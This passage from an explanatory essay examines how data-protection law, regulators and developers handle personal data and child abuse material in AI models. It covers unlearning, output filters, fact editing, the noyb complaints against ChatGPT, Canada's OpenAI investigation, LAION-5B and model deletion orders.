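- If the model still contains personal data and the same developer deploys it, regulators decide case by case whether the original breach makes the deployment unlawful too.
- If another company deploys it, regulators also consider whether that company properly checked how the model was made. It can't ignore a court's finding that the training was unlawful.
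- If the developer makes the model anonymous first, the GDPR no longer applies to running it, and the original breach doesn't affect that. Regulators can still penalise the training.

In the third case, a successful edit would mean that the model was no longer subject to the legal consequences of its training, so an edit has more legal weight here than Utsunomiya and colleagues give it in copyright. But the developer has to prove anonymity, and claiming to have unlearned the data would not be enough.

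When regulators find a breach, they can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The EDPB lists output filters and "post-training techniques that attempt to remove or suppress personal data" among the extra safeguards that can help a developer justify its processing, which is a more modest role than fulfilling an erasure request under Article 17.

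### What developers do with requests

In July 2025, technical experts discussed unlearning with data protection regulators from several countries. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) reports that the experts agreed developers did not yet routinely retrain models or edit their weights to remove information. Most developers relied on filters that stop the information from reaching the user.

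The experts gave several reasons. Retraining for each request costs too much. Saving up requests for the next scheduled retraining works only if the developer retrains, and many now prefer to update an existing model. Finding the data is also hard because people write the same address in many ways. A model may also infer information that no text states outright, as it might with Angela Merkel's mother tongue.

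Erasure can also draw attention to the person who asked for it. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites research in which comparing a model before and after unlearning revealed whose data the developer had removed. This was sometimes more reliable than attacking the original model to find out whose data it contained. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, from October 2026, found that an edited image model can similarly reveal which concepts its developer erased. A developer that has already published the original model can't prevent such comparisons by withholding it now.

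Hutson and colleagues recommend the more rigorous methods for requests with legal consequences, and filters for everyday safety. This is sensible for a company that runs its own model, but developers rarely use the rigorous methods.

Canadian regulators have since dealt with a similar problem under their own laws. On 6 May 2026, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and three provincial regulators published *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which covers GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind early versions of ChatGPT. The federal office and those of Alberta and British Columbia found that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for its use of personal information. The federal office's *Backgrounder* adds that OpenAI didn't give everyone an accessible and effective way to correct or delete their information.

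OpenAI told the regulators that, to protect people, it had excluded certain categories of websites from the training data, filtered users' conversations, and trained the models to withhold private details such as home addresses. By OpenAI's own evaluation, which it did not corroborate, this training worked 98 per cent of the time in GPT-3.5 and 100 per cent in GPT-4. But the training covered fewer kinds of information than the law does, and OpenAI had no way to measure whether the models would disclose opinions or rumours about someone.

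OpenAI responded to the consent problem by retiring both models instead of editing them. It trained their successors with new safeguards, including a tool that masks identifying details in the training data. The federal office declared this part of the complaint conditionally resolved. Alberta and British Columbia did not, because their laws require consent for information from public websites, and masking names does not provide it.

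### The duty of accuracy

The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate. Under Article 5(1)(d), organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay, and Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. noyb, a privacy group in Vienna, has filed two complaints that test how these rules apply to a chatbot.

The first, from April 2024, concerned the date of birth of the group's founder, Max Schrems. TRT World's *Austrian group slams ChatGPT for 'uncorrectable errors'* reports noyb's account that ChatGPT repeatedly got the date wrong and that OpenAI refused to correct or erase it, saying this was impossible. Engadget's *ChatGPT reportedly accused innocent man of murdering his children* reports that OpenAI offered only to block the information on certain prompts.

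In the second, much more serious case, a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was. Fortune (2025) reports that it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, had tried to kill the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. He had done none of this, but the answer correctly gave the number and sex of his children and the name of his home town. On 20 March 2025, the group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian regulator, alleging a breach of the duty of accuracy (*Complaint*, 2025). noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model so that it no longer produces inaccurate results.

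The evidence is incomplete. The Decoder could not reproduce the accusation in ChatGPT or four other chatbots. The group noyb published a screenshot but not the whole conversation. Holmen had asked about his brother earlier in that conversation, so his questions may have influenced the answer. The group claims the accusation also appeared in other users' accounts but has published no evidence of this.

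ChatGPT no longer described Holmen as a murderer once it could search the web and use current results. Neither an edit nor a filter seems to have changed the answer. According to TRT World's *ChatGPT cooks up 'horror story', faces complaint*, noyb maintains that the false information is still in the system.

The Irish regulator has since taken over the case. The campaign group noyb lists it as pending, with no update since June 2025. The law may change before there is a decision. noyb's *AI*, from September 2026, accuses Ireland, which currently chairs the meetings of EU governments, of proposing in a leaked document to put AI companies' interests ahead of people's rights. This description of the proposal comes from noyb, which opposes it.

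### Whether fact editing could correct false statements

noyb's claim that the accusation remains in the system assumes that it was there to begin with. Jansen, in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*, argues that such errors are not copies of mistakes in the training data. The model makes them up as it writes. He therefore asks whether an invented statement is personal data at all, and thinks that this depends on whether it reads as fact or fiction. The EDPB accepts that inaccurate information which a model has inferred about someone can be personal data. An answer that names a real man, describes his family correctly and presents his crimes as fact seems a clear example.

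The two complaints pose very different problems for a fact editor. Schrems's date of birth fits the usual format of subject, relation and object, so an editor could probably correct it. But that would put his real date of birth into the weights, which would then hold more personal data than before. noyb argued that ChatGPT should have told users it didn't have the information, so deleting the date and training the model to give that answer would address the complaint better.

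In Holmen's case, there may be no stored fact to edit. An edit could change the answer to the question he asked, but the model might still invent a fraud conviction when another user asks about him. Holmen needs a model that makes up nothing about him. Training can encourage a model not to invent details about people it has little information on, but correcting false statements one by one cannot produce that general behavior.

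Editors such as ROME identify their subject by the words of its name, but the law protects a particular person, who may share that name with others. Editing a model's output about one Anna Hansen may therefore change its output about every Anna Hansen. Blocking prompts that contain her name has the same drawback.

Suppose a developer used fact editing to handle 10,000 correction requests. In Liu and colleagues' test with that many edits, one of the more stable methods ranked the new answer first for 91.3 per cent of the original prompts. At that rate, the correction would fail for 870 people even on the exact question they had complained about. It would also fail for about half of the reworded questions, and most of the answers that should have stayed the same would change. Some of those answers would be about other people, who could then complain that the model was now wrong about them.

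Retrieval suits this task better. A store of corrections can hold a separate entry for each person, with enough detail to distinguish people who share a name. The store would contain personal data, including a note that Holmen is not a murderer, so the company would have to protect it. Since the GDPR requires only reasonable steps, a regulator might accept a combination of search, stored corrections and training the model not to guess. That combination would not work for downloaded models, because their users can leave out the store.

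Whichever method a company uses, it has to know how often its model is wrong about people. The Canadian regulators found that OpenAI had not met its duty of accuracy. In OpenAI's own tests on general subjects such as history and science, between 20 and 50 per cent of answers were marked wrong, depending on the model and the subject. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, until recently OpenAI had not checked whether what ChatGPT told users about individuals was accurate.

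### Child abuse images in a training set

The law on child sexual abuse material is much simpler, since possessing or distributing it is a crime almost everywhere. Anyone who copies or views the images harms the victims again. A developer therefore has a duty to keep such images out of its training data and to stop its model from producing new ones.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the public dataset that supplied Stable Diffusion's training images, included links to child sexual abuse material. The dataset consists of more than five billion captioned web links to images. The researchers found 3,226 suspected cases, of which child-protection organisations and other outside partners confirmed 1,008. The suspected cases amount to roughly one link in 1.8 million, but the researchers considered this an undercount, partly because many of the links no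 longer worked.

LAION, the German non-profit organisation behind the dataset, withdrew it at once. In August 2024 it released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links that matched child-protection organisations' lists of known material. The cleaned version helps anyone who trains a new model but, as Gray and Smith point out, deleting data from a training set does not change a model already trained on it.

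The Stanford researchers had recommended that distributors withdraw models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless they had added safeguards. Runway removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, in August 2024, but many people already had copies. Version 1.4, the usual test model for concept erasure, was also trained on LAION's data.

Stable Diffusion's developers warned in the notes for the first version that the training data contained adult material and that the model was not fit for use in products without further safety mechanisms. For version 2.0, they used an automatic detector to filter explicit pictures out of the training data. This roughly halved the number of images with exposed body parts, by Gandikota and colleagues' count.

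### Why clean data is not enough

As with copyrighted characters, a model may still be able to produce illegal images after every such image has been removed from its training data, because image generators combine things they have learned from separate pictures. To prevent this, a developer has to consider what the model could produce by combining content from the lawful images, and also restrict its outputs.

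Concept erasure can reduce the number of illegal images a model produces, but the acceptable rate of failure is effectively zero. Even with the best published eraser in Zhu's comparison, 1.4 per cent of pictures still contained nudity. In many countries it would be a crime to generate illegal images to test the erasure, so researchers measure nudity in general and have to assume that the result also applies to illegal images. Filters can catch some of what the erasure misses, but neither safeguard is secure in a model that people have downloaded.

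An edit also does not fulfil the first duty, because the developer still used the images. Victims may object to that use even if the model never produces anything similar. The measures that help them are removing the links, reporting the material so that websites take it down, and withdrawing the models trained on it.

### Deleting the model

Regulators can order a developer to delete a model, which avoids the question of what an edit would leave behind. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) did this in 2021 in its case against Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about its face recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. Everalbum had to delete those photos and the models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos.

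Lawyers call this remedy algorithmic disgorgement, because it takes away what the company gained from the data. The FTC has not always required it. Hutson and colleagues quote one of its commissioners, Rohit Chopra, who objected in 2019 that a settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data let Google keep the algorithms it had trained on that data. A company that deletes the data but keeps the model continues to profit from what Hutson and colleagues call an "algorithmic shadow" of the data, which remains in the model.

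Deleting a model removes everything it learned, including whatever it inferred, and nobody has to design a probe to check the result, as they would after an edit. But deletion also destroys what the model learned lawfully. That loss is acceptable for a small face recogniser built mostly on misused photographs, but it would be hard to justify deleting a large language model because of one wrong date of birth. Hutson and colleagues therefore want the remedy to match the gravity of the breach, with targeted unlearning for lesser cases and deletion for the worst. The EDPB similarly tells regulators to weigh the gravity of the breach, the risk to people, the amount of data and the feasibility of the measure.

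These factors can conflict. The illegal images in LAION-5B made up a tiny share of the data, but the offence was extremely serious. The case for withdrawing Stable Diffusion 1.5 was stronger because newer models could do the same work. Newer models could also replace GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so OpenAI gave up little by retiring them. Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds* reports that it had already done so when the Canadian regulators published their findings.

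Deleting a model achieves little, however, if its developer keeps the training data. The Canadian regulators noted that OpenAI had kept the datasets used for its early models and was still training on them. The order against Everalbum covered the photographs as well as the models, which made it harder for the company to rebuild the models.
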